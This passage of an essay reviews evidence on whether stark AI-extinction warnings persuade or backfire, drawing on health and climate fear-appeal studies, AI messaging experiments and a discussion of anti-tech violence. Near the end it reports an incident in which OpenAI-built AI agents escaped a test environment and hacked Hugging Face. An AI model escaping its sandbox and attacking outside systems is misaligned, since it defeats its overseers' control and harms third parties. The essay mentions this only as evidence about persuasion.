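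Counting actions still leaves out the lawmakers who never agreed to meet her, and any who became less willing to meet other AI safety groups. The survey at Soares's Harvard talk has a similar gap. MIRI expects some such losses and accepts that people may discount it or stop inviting it in the short term. To measure these losses, ControlAI could randomly send half of a parliament an invitation that mentions extinction and the other half a milder one, then compare how many accept and what they do a year later. Campaigners who prefer milder messages also can't see whom they lose, because they never meet the people a starker warning would have won over.

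### The objection from violence

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he had written on PauseAI's chat server in December that it was "time to actually act," and a moderator had warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics."

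Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares fears about AI with the apocalyptic beliefs of the Islamic State and some white supremacists. A man accused of an attack had told podcast reporters beforehand that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams wants people to describe the risks soberly without hiding them, and she directs much of her criticism at the heads of AI companies.

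Yudkowsky replies that calling for a law is different from calling for individual violence. He admits that his treaty would rest on force, but argues that people can predict lawful force and avoid it by obeying the law. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that attacks would fail to achieve their aim, because companies and states have far more force than the attackers and AI development is spread across thousands of researchers on several continents. *You can't trust violence* maintains that people worried about extinction have firmly opposed violence. Its author once warned AI companies' security teams about a former leader of Stop AI who had disappeared after hinting at violence.

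These are good reasons not to attack anyone, but Abrams is worried about the rare listener who ignores them. Her evidence doesn't show how much campaigners' language adds to that danger. She cites a poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans believed they were living in the end times, but almost none of them commit violence because of it. A survey experiment couldn't settle this either, since it would miss a reaction that occurs in one reader in a million. A person quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says, reasonably, that it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community for such attacks but that preventing radicalization has to be an active effort.

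Campaigners can do some of this without softening their description of the danger. They can ask for a law while warning of extinction, and they can avoid portraying individual researchers as villains. One commenter on Soares's post wanted instead to publicly shame people who work at AI companies as evil. Soares, who moderated the discussion, treated the question of whether those workers are evil as a distraction, and campaigners can warn that everyone could die without answering it.

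### Where the two views make different predictions

Alfour thinks that "Persuasion is literally the easiest step," and that the hard parts are getting people's attention, informing them and finding something useful for them to do. If he is right, randomly chosen people who read a clear account of the extinction risk should become more worried than people who read nothing, and more willing to support a ban on superintelligence than people who read about job losses. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect many of them to reject the account instead. They think that people tend to avoid messages about their own deaths, so explaining the danger more fully should do little to win them over.

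The two sides also disagree about what more publicity would achieve. Concern about losing control of AI had stopped growing, and Trippenbach and colleagues take this as a sign that repeating the message won't reach many more people. ControlAI's staff think most people still haven't had the danger explained to them. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots such as ChatGPT. If ignorance is the main obstacle, concern should start rising again as more people hear a full explanation.

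## The view that it depends on the remedy and the speaker, with evidence from health and climate

Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to turn away from talk of extinction, while Soares expects many to listen. Both could be right about different listeners if the effect depends on the remedy and the speaker. Two theories of persuasion that long predate the current debate about AI support this third view. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model explains why the remedy might matter, and research on discrepancy, the distance between a claim and what the listener already believes, explains why the speaker might matter too.

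### Judging the threat, then the remedy

Witte, a communication researcher, published a model in 1992 to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. In the model, a listener first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to harm her. *A Tailored Motivational Messages Library*, which applies the model to messages for sleep apnea patients, explains that a listener who finds the threat trivial or irrelevant ignores the message without considering the remedy.

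If a threat seems serious to people, they become frightened and consider what they could do about it. Their judgment of what they can do is their sense of efficacy. It combines response efficacy, the belief that the remedy works, with self-efficacy, the belief that they can help bring it about.

Her response depends on how the two judgments compare. If the remedy seems equal to the threat, she acts against the danger, for example by getting a vaccine or calling her senator. Witte called this danger control. If the remedy seems too weak, she tries to reduce her fear instead, which Witte called fear control. She might avoid the subject, decide that the writer is exaggerating, or get angry at being manipulated.

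Suppose a campaigner writes two messages. The first reads, "Companies are building AI that could kill everyone within ten years." The second repeats that sentence and adds, "A law requiring safety tests would greatly reduce that risk. The Senate votes on Thursday, and your senator's office is counting calls." A reader rates each message for threat and efficacy from 1 to 7. The scores below are invented, and subtracting threat from efficacy simplifies a scoring method that Witte later developed for health campaigns.

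| | Warning alone | Warning with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7 | 7 |
| Susceptibility | 5 | 5 |
| Threat (average) | 6 | 6 |
| Response efficacy | 2 | 6 |
| Self-efficacy | 3 | 7 |
| Efficacy (average) | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Efficacy minus threat | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Predicted reaction | Defends herself against the fear | Calls her senator |

The two messages are equally stark, so starkness can't explain the difference. Softening the first message until the threat scored 4 wouldn't be enough, because efficacy would still be lower. The campaigner would have to bring the threat below 2.5, and by then the reader might not care enough to think about a remedy.

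Another reader might rate her susceptibility at 1 because she thinks AI takeovers happen only in films. She never considers the remedy, so the second message works no better on her than the first. The campaigner would need to convince her that the danger is real. Neither reader calls the senator, so a campaigner who counts only calls can't tell them apart.

The model is easier to apply to a vaccine than to a law, because a tetanus shot protects the person who gets it whatever anyone else does. A reader might believe that MIRI's treaty would remove the danger from AI if every government signed it, but that no government will. For her, the treaty's response efficacy is high if she assumes it is signed, and close to zero if she considers how likely that is. A modest law might therefore do more for efficacy than a treaty that matches the size of the threat, because people can imagine it passing.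 But a reader who has just learned that everyone could die may doubt that a modest law, such as one requiring annual safety reports, would be enough to protect her.

### How far a claim is from what people already believe

In 1966, the psychologists Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko had students read an essay arguing that people need less sleep than they think. Versions of the essay recommended anywhere from eight hours a night down to none. Some students believed that a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist had written it, and others that the director of a YMCA had. As the recommendation fell below the usual eight hours, students changed their minds more, up to a point, and then less. The most persuasive recommendation was about three hours when the essay was attributed to the YMCA director and about one hour when it was attributed to the physiologist.

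An essay about sleep gave students little reason to be frightened, so fear probably doesn't explain their reaction. Someone who only wanted the right answer would react the same way, because a surprising claim is evidence about the speaker as well as about the world. A driver will take another route if a stranger says the bridge ahead is closed, but she will doubt him if he says every bridge in the country closed this morning. If she trusts the speaker, he can make a more surprising claim before she starts to doubt him instead of her own beliefs.

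This can be written as a simple formula. The change in a listener's belief equals the distance between the speaker's estimate and her own, multiplied by the weight she gives the speaker. The weight falls as the distance grows. Suppose a listener thinks that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and hears a higher figure from either a stranger or a scientist she trusts. With invented weights, her estimate might change like this:

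| Speaker's estimate | Weight given to stranger | Her new estimate | Weight given to scientist | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 5.5% | 0.80 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 10.8% | 0.50 | 25.5% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 3.0% | 0.30 | 30.4% |

The stranger persuades the listener most by saying 50 percent, while the scientist persuades her most by saying 99 percent. A campaigner who believes the figure is 99 percent can't honestly say 50, but she could ask a scientist who agrees with her to give the talk.

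Discrepancy, the gap between a message and what the listener already believes, is different from severity. "There is a 2 percent chance that AI will kill everyone" is a stark message, but it hardly differs from what this listener already thinks. "AI will take every job in this town by Christmas" is much less severe and much harder to believe. Discrepancy limits how severe a useful message can be only because people tend to think worse outcomes are less likely. The limit would exist even without motivated reasoning.

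The two theories imply different fixes for a failed message. If the reader was too frightened, the campaigner should add a remedy. If the reader found the claim far-fetched, a remedy won't help, and one as drastic as a worldwide ban might make the message sound stranger. A more credible speaker could help in both cases, since the reader would trust the speaker about the remedy as well as the danger. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by measuring fear, because a reader who finds the warning absurd should feel fairly calm.

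### What health researchers found

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors health warnings that appeal to fear, whereas the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Several teams have tried to settle the disagreement with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 248 samples totaling 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). An effect of this size would put about 61 percent of people who saw a fear appeal above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 percent if the appeal had no effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which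 fear appeals backfire and found none.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested whether more fear is better. In 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear, they compared the most frightening message with the moderate one. The difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The extra fear made no clear difference on average, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect in either direction. They suggest that beyond a certain level, adding more fear neither helps nor hurts. If the same is true of AI, the dispute between advocates of mild and stark messages may matter less than either side thinks.

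Severity alone was also less useful than severity combined with susceptibility. A breast cancer message conveys severity if it tells a woman that the disease kills many women, and susceptibility if it adds that one woman in fourteen gets it and that she runs this risk too. Messages that raised only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behavior was uncertain, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.42. When messages raised both, the interval for behavior was 0.24 to 0.63. Campaigners who emphasize how terrible extinction would be may be neglecting the more useful point that it could happen to the reader.

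The evidence also did not clearly support terror management theory, which predicts that messages mentioning death do worse when they ask people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as a tan. Messages in 89 of the samples used the word "death." The averages did point in the predicted direction, at −0.11 for messages that mentioned death and 0.48 for those that did not, but only six samples were in the second group, and the two confidence intervals overlapped.

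The results on remedies support the third view more clearly. Fear appeals with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. However, this compares different studies, and researchers who included a remedy may also have chosen easier behaviors or written better messages.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, covering only intentions and behavior. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they stated that the remedy works, and 0.18 when they gave no information about this. Telling people that they were capable of carrying out the remedy made no difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without it). If this applies to AI, campaigners should prioritize explaining why safety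 tests would prevent a disaster over explaining how easy it is to call a senator.

This finding also relies mostly on differences between studies. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of efficacy separately, and its results make little sense under Witte's model. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that in this experiment, which was about exercise, the fear appeal had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy message, 0.75 with response efficacy, −0.11 with self-efficacy and 1.22 with both. Each figure comes from only 40 people, so the pattern may be noise.

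The meta-analyses also disagree about how much the effects of fear appeals vary. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that about 85 percent of the variation between samples was real rather than sampling error. Bigsby and Albarracín, with a narrower set of studies and outcomes, put this at only 23 percent. If the lower figure is right, fear appeals have fairly similar effects in most conditions, which makes "it depends" a less useful answer.

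Most of these studies also provide little evidence about what people do later. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and made people more likely to look for information and tell others. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

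### When people hear no remedy

The meta-analyses disagree about how well frightening messages work when efficacy is low. A strong version of Witte's theory predicts that such messages backfire, because people defend themselves against the fear, while a weaker version predicts only that they work less well. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the weaker version is right, since messages without an efficacy statement still had a positive effect.

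In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were more pessimistic. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behavior, and just six studies qualified. A more threatening message changed behavior only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31. Raising efficacy also changed behavior only when the threat was high, with an effect size of 0.71. They advise using threatening messages only after pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

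The two teams partly measured different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted attitudes and intentions as well as behavior, and people can change their attitudes without giving anything up. They also classified messages by whether they contained an efficacy statement, but a message without one may not leave people feeling helpless if they already know a remedy. A smoker who reads that cigarettes cause cancer already knows he could quit. Few readers have a similar remedy in mind for superintelligence, so an AI warning that doesn't offer one may be closer to the low-efficacy messages in Peters and colleagues' six studies.

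Bigsby and Albarracín separated messages that omitted efficacy from those that undermined it, for example by saying that condoms sometimes fail. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive average effect of 0.23. Messages that described the recommended behavior as difficult had an average effect of 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. Neither kind backfired on average, but the first estimate comes from about 1,300 people and the second from fewer than 600.

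Individual experiments support both sides. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 study of 555 people, one of the larger studies in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, the fear appeal had an effect of 0.81 on intentions when efficacy was high and −0.01 when it was low. In a 1966 experiment in Taiwan with about 700 participants, the effect on behavior was 1.71 with high efficacy and still 0.36 with low efficacy.

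The evidence that including a remedy helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that omitting one backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues do list Peters and colleagues' meta-analysis among those that found negative effects, and six studies are too few to rule out a backfire. Still, campaigners have more reason to worry that a stark message without a remedy will waste money than that it will drive people away.

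### How much the speaker matters

There is much less evidence about speakers. Three of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues list varied the source's credibility. The closest to the third view is a 1975 Japanese experiment by Fukada, which varied both credibility and efficacy. The fear appeal had an effect of −0.19 when the source was less credible and efficacy was low, 0.31 when only efficacy was raised, 0.58 when only credibility was raised, and 0.89 when both were raised.

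In this experiment the speaker mattered at least as much as the remedy, and the fear appeal failed only when both were lacking. But all the participants were women, and each figure comes from 76 people, so its margin of error is about ±0.45. The other two studies had mixed results. In an experiment by Umeh, the effect was 0.25 with a credible source and 0.06 with a less credible one. In one by de Hoog and colleagues, the less credible source did slightly better, but each comparison had only 30 participants.

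Credibility also depends on the audience. A reader who admires universities might trust a computer scientist, while one who thinks professors exaggerate to get grants might be suspicious. With a retired general, the same two readers might react the other way round. Advice to "use a credible speaker" is therefore incomplete unless the campaigner knows whom her readers trust.

### Dire warnings about the climate

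Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than tetanus is, because most remedies require governments to act. Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), a well-known climate study that people cite against stark messages, tested the just-world explanation of why people dismiss dire warnings.

In the first of their two experiments, 97 students read a dire message about global warming, either with solutions or without them. According to a later summary by Willer and colleagues, the message with solutions made strong believers in a just world less skeptical about climate change, while the one without solutions made them more skeptical. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern. The result supports the third view better than it supports avoiding stark messages.

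Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, which had 45 online participants from 15 American cities. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" to strengthen their belief in a just world. The others unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. Everyone then watched two videos from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity. In one, a train speeds toward a small girl. In the other, anxious children imitate a ticking clock while they describe the devastation to come. Afterwards, the group primed to believe in a just world was 29 percent more skeptical than the others and 21 percent less willing to reduce its carbon footprint.

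Everyone in this experiment watched the same videos, so it showed at most that the videos had different effects on people in different frames of mind. It did not compare a dire message with a milder one, or a message that offered solutions with one that did not.

Kaplan's *Scientific American* article left out the comparison between messages with and without solutions. A reader would conclude from its headline that dire warnings increase skepticism in general. Feinberg and Willer's paper contributed to this simplification. Its subtitle says that dire messages reduce belief in global warming, and its abstract suggests that less dire messages could work better. A campaigner who relied on the headline would tone down the danger, whereas one who relied on the first experiment would describe it in full and add a solution.

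Keith Gaby, the Environmental Defense Fund's communications director for climate, told Kaplan that strong messages still help activate people who already agree. The charity had aimed one of its current advertisements at Congress. Gaby said he would consider the findings more seriously if he were spending $50 million to persuade skeptics.

In 2021, Willer, Feinberg and colleagues wrote that the original studies had been too small for such an influential result, and that public opinion had changed since then. They proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in all, about 48 times as many as the two original experiments combined. The first experiment had fewer than 50 students for each message, and its main claim was only about those who strongly believed in a just world.

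### Larger climate studies

Three members of that team also worked on a much larger project, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first ran five replication studies of three highly cited messaging strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found only limited evidence that these strategies persuade people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies in a megastudy, a single experiment that tests many messages at once. A journal had reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected the data, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most interesting result.

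The megastudy had 13,544 American participants. Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes. A 4-point shift could help a campaign that reaches millions of people, but it is far smaller than the effects that made the original research famous.

Voelkel and colleagues also found that the messages worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats, which is some evidence against theories that persuasion depends heavily on matching the message to the audience. The researchers could say little about why the successful messages worked, because the most effective ones changed several possible causes at once. For example, if a message made people feel both more threatened and more capable, they couldn't tell which feeling had changed people's minds.

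In another megastudy, nearly 250 researchers tested climate messages on 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Messages about dire consequences increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 percent, more than any other messages tested.

Gloomy messages did much worse on other outcomes. Writing on the website Resilience, members of the research team report that such messages were among the worst for changing beliefs or support for climate policy. They were the very worst for effortful action, measured by a task that let participants contribute to planting trees. Here the messages backfired in the strict sense, since people who had read one were significantly less likely to make the effort than people in a neutral control group.

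That result weakens the reassurance from the health studies, which found no backfire on average. It also makes it risky to judge a stark message by how widely people share it. But Witte's model is only one possible explanation. A gloomy message might have put people in a bad mood and made them less willing to do a boring task for any cause. It is unclear whether people who do less work in an online experiment would also be less likely to call a senator.

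Other findings about gloomy messages have been less stable. An experiment published in 2018 found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see the risk as greater and strengthened their intentions to become active. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and found neither effect. Campaigners should be wary of any single experiment on this subject, whichever side it favors.

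The most relevant outcome for an AI campaign may be collective action, such as protesting or lobbying. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messaging came out ahead in a test of 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. One approach asked people to write about patriotic reasons for protecting the environment. However, positive messaging differs from adding a remedy to a stark warning, and a campaigner could do both.

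### People expected skeptics to resist

Campaigners often choose mild messages because they expect skeptics to reject strong ones. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*. From 3.6 million news articles about climate change, they selected 60 that survey participants had judged likely to persuade skeptics. They then asked 795 people to predict how these articles would affect readers with different views.

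Tohidi and colleagues randomly assigned skeptics to read either one of the 60 articles or an unrelated article about space exploration or education. Among the 935 skeptics in the final analysis, reading about climate change raised belief that the problem is serious by 0.23 standard deviations. Climate advocates had predicted almost no effect on skeptics, and skeptics had predicted that the articles would make other skeptics more skeptical, by about half a standard deviation. Even the 35 articles that both groups had expected to backfire were persuasive on average.

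Tohidi and colleagues' forecasters also could not predict which articles would work best. This is a reason for caution about Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking of AI messages, which relied on people's judgments of what was compelling. But the people ranking the AI messages judged them for themselves, whereas the forecasters guessed how someone else would react.

Although beliefs changed, support for climate policies, intentions to act and donations stayed about the same across the whole sample. Policy support did rise among weakly skeptical people, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Strong skeptics changed their beliefs less and reported slightly more negative emotions.

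Tohidi and colleagues suggest that the articles failed to change behavior because they described the problem and said little about policies or about what readers could do. This explanation fits the third view, but they also consider a simpler one, that skeptics didn't act out of preference rather than ignorance. Researchers could test the two explanations by adding a remedy to half of the articles.

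The articles in the study were ordinary news stories in fairly unemotional language, so the study doesn't show how readers would have reacted to an apocalyptic one. The researchers also hid where each article came from, and a skeptic who accepted an anonymous article might have rejected the same text from a newspaper they dislike.

### How similar AI is to health and climate

Health campaigns usually offer a remedy that protects the person who uses it. About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis were about health, and only 11 of the 158 comparisons were about environmental or social concerns. The average effect for those 11 was 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear differences between topics, but if Bigsby and Albarracín's figures are right, a campaigner should expect the effect of an AI warning to be closer to that of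 a climate message than a cancer message.

The participants also differ from the people an AI campaign needs to reach. About half of the samples that Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed were aged 18 to 22, and women made up 74 percent of participants on average. Most experiments showed people only one message, but the public hears about AI constantly, from companies and comedians as well as campaigners.

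The effect of a warning also depends on what people are asked to do. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an effect size of 0.43 when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccine, and 0.21 when they recommended a repeated behavior, such as exercise. Signing a petition about AI is a one-time action, while campaigning until a law passes and then defending it for years is closer to a repeated behavior.

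Extinction from AI is also harder to believe than the dangers in these studies. Patients don't doubt that cancer exists, and climate campaigners can point to a strong scientific consensus and to floods that have already happened. AI researchers disagree about the chance of extinction. The gap between a warning and what its audience already believes should therefore limit AI warnings more than health or climate warnings, and the choice of speaker should matter more.

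On the other hand, people have had decades to settle their views on climate change and smoking, and many haven't yet settled their views on AI. A 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, one of the studies Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, suggests that this could greatly affect how people respond to warnings. Fear appeals about marijuana had almost no effect on the intentions of users or non-users. A fear appeal about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, among the largest in the collection. Nobody had tried the drug, knew anyone who enjoyed it, or had heard earlier warnings about it that turned out to be exaggerated. AI was closer to the fictional drug in 2022 than it is now, when more than a billion people use it and many like it.

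None of the health messages threatened everyone at once, but one small experiment, Powell's 1965 study, also in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, varied who was in danger. A threat to the listener's family had an effect of 0.84 on attitudes, compared with 0.01 for a threat to the nation and −0.52 for a threat to the listener himself. All the participants were men, and no comparison had more than 28 of them, so these figures are very uncertain. If the pattern is real, mentioning a listener's friends and family, as PauseAI advises, may work better than telling him that humanity will end or that he will die.

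## Whether stark AI warnings lower belief

Researchers have tested warnings about AI, so campaigners don't have to rely only on studies of vaccines and climate change. In the largest experiments with a control group, people who read about catastrophe came away thinking the danger was greater. But nobody seems to have tested whether people believe a warning less when the outcome is worse and the rest of the warning is the same. Campaigners need to know this to choose between a stark message and a milder one.

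### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, on 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. In the first, people who saw headlines about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause such risks 0.28 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who saw no headlines. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points on the same scale. An average rises by 0.25 points if one reader in four moves up a point and the others don't change.

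Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Anyone who tests that many will probably find a few effects by luck, so they adjusted their p-values upward. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed. Both increases remained significant after the adjustment. In the third experiment, which also used a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points. This is proportionally about half as large, and it was not significant after adjustment.

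These results are good evidence that stark warnings don't generally backfire, but the wording of the question limits them. It covered what AI could cause as well as what it would cause, so someone could give a higher answer while still thinking that extinction would never happen. The headlines also imitated the *New York Times*, and a reader who takes a sober headline seriously might still dismiss a leaflet.

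### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics object instead that extinction warnings draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed stories about existential risk as fearmongering and urged people to discuss "actual risks" instead. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*.

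If the critics are right, people who have just read about extinction should take the immediate harms less seriously. Hoes and Gilardi measured this in several ways and repeated each measurement in June 2024. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed each measure, with the adjusted p-value in brackets.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
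| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It was just short of statistical significance, and the estimate in the larger repeat was in the opposite direction. Based on the rest of the table, reading about extinction may make people take other harms slightly more seriously, which would make sense if any bad news about AI makes them warier of it.

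The critics might also mean that stories about extinction leave newspapers less space for stories about deepfakes. A survey of readers can't test this, because coverage of deepfakes could shrink even if readers stayed just as concerned about them.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi summarizes the experiments by saying that people worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. That summary describes how people felt about the two kinds of risk, not how the headlines affected them. It also fits the likelihood ratings better than the impact ratings, because participants thought immediate harms were more likely but expected both kinds of risk to have about the same impact if they occurred.

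That is an odd belief about existential risks and biased decisions. One possible explanation is that a scale from 1 to 10 leaves too little room at the top, since someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

### Fear, hope and credibility

A smaller, earlier experiment asked readers whether they found the warning credible. Johanna Roniger ran it for her master's dissertation at Oxford and describes it in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* (2024). She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses it or people lose control of it. One described only the risks, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one began with fear and ended with hope.

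The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Among people who read the fearful article, 9 percent rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's.

That second figure matters because an average can rise even when a minority of readers reject a warning, if the others move up enough. If the warning had made many of Roniger's readers dismiss the danger altogether, more of them should have chosen the lowest rating, but far fewer did.

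Readers found the fearful article less credible, and Roniger's analysis suggests that this reduced its effect on perceived risk. So people who expect stark messages to make a speaker less credible are partly right. In this case, though, the fear that the article aroused raised perceived risk by more than the loss of credibility lowered it.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles could easily be due to chance. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's result partly to its credibility and partly to its readers' greater confidence that regulation would work, which fits the view that the remedy matters. The fearful article raised support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

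Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts might explain the results. Because all three articles described the same catastrophes, her experiment can help writers decide what to say alongside a stark claim, but not whether to make one.

Events can also make a warning more credible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which American participants reacted to a script about AI risk. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

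By August, details had come out about a real incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with this story, and participants stopped regarding the catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering. Most had not heard about the incident before, and many were horrified.

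This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that people struggle with AI catastrophe because they have nothing to compare it with. It also suggests that campaigners can now solve this problem while still talking about catastrophe. But Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other things between the rounds. For example, the August script admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which alone might have disarmed some skeptics.

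### Asking the same people twice

Before Soares's talk at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power for humanity, at 40 to 60 percent. After it, the median was 60 to 80 percent, and the average had risen from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Kestin and Soares found that people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

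| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. Soares would expect this pattern if most people have never heard the full case. But even the newcomers started with estimates about as high as everyone else's, so they were not skeptics. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question gave a median of 5 percent. People answering the Harvard question were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded," which probably raised their estimates.

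Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin, the other author, moderated the discussion and put counterarguments to Soares, such as that AI systems trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with such points. But only two experts lowered their estimates, which may be too few to need explaining.

A larger concern is that 40 attendees filled in the first survey but have no matching second one. They would include anyone who found the talk ridiculous and left early. Of those who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. If 23 of the missing 40 had lowered theirs and the other 17 had not changed, as many people would have lowered their estimates as raised them.

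The newest before-and-after test comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little effect. To check that a text could change views at all, the researchers also had 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms.

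The packet gave these readers a much more negative view of AI's effect on society. It did not clearly change their minds about whether humans might lose control of AI, the danger that matters most here, though 97 people may have been too few to show a change.

They also expressed less confidence after the reading that testing can make AI safe. If the warnings caused this, a campaigner who warns of extinction and then asks for a law requiring safety tests would be reducing people's confidence in the solution she proposes. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and people may have sounded less confident only because the second set was harder to answer optimistically. Comparing the Doomsday readers with the people who read neutral articles about AI would help to settle this.

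Older before-and-after studies found larger changes. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* (2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent after they saw a news article or video about the danger. Videos worked better than articles. The nonprofit also reported how many people became more aware of the danger, but this measure could not have revealed a backfire because it counted a lower estimate as "no effect."

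In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people each read one of four short explanations of AI risk, then asked whether it had changed their concern. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned and 2 percent said less. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the question offered three answers for "more concerned" and only one for "less concerned," and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

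Of these researchers, only Hou and colleagues also surveyed a group before and after a text that contained no warning, but they compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier ones. People who have just read about a danger can guess what answers the researcher hopes for, and some will give them.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning AI experts to different readings. One was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was an ordinary *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not significant, and the scenario had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article.

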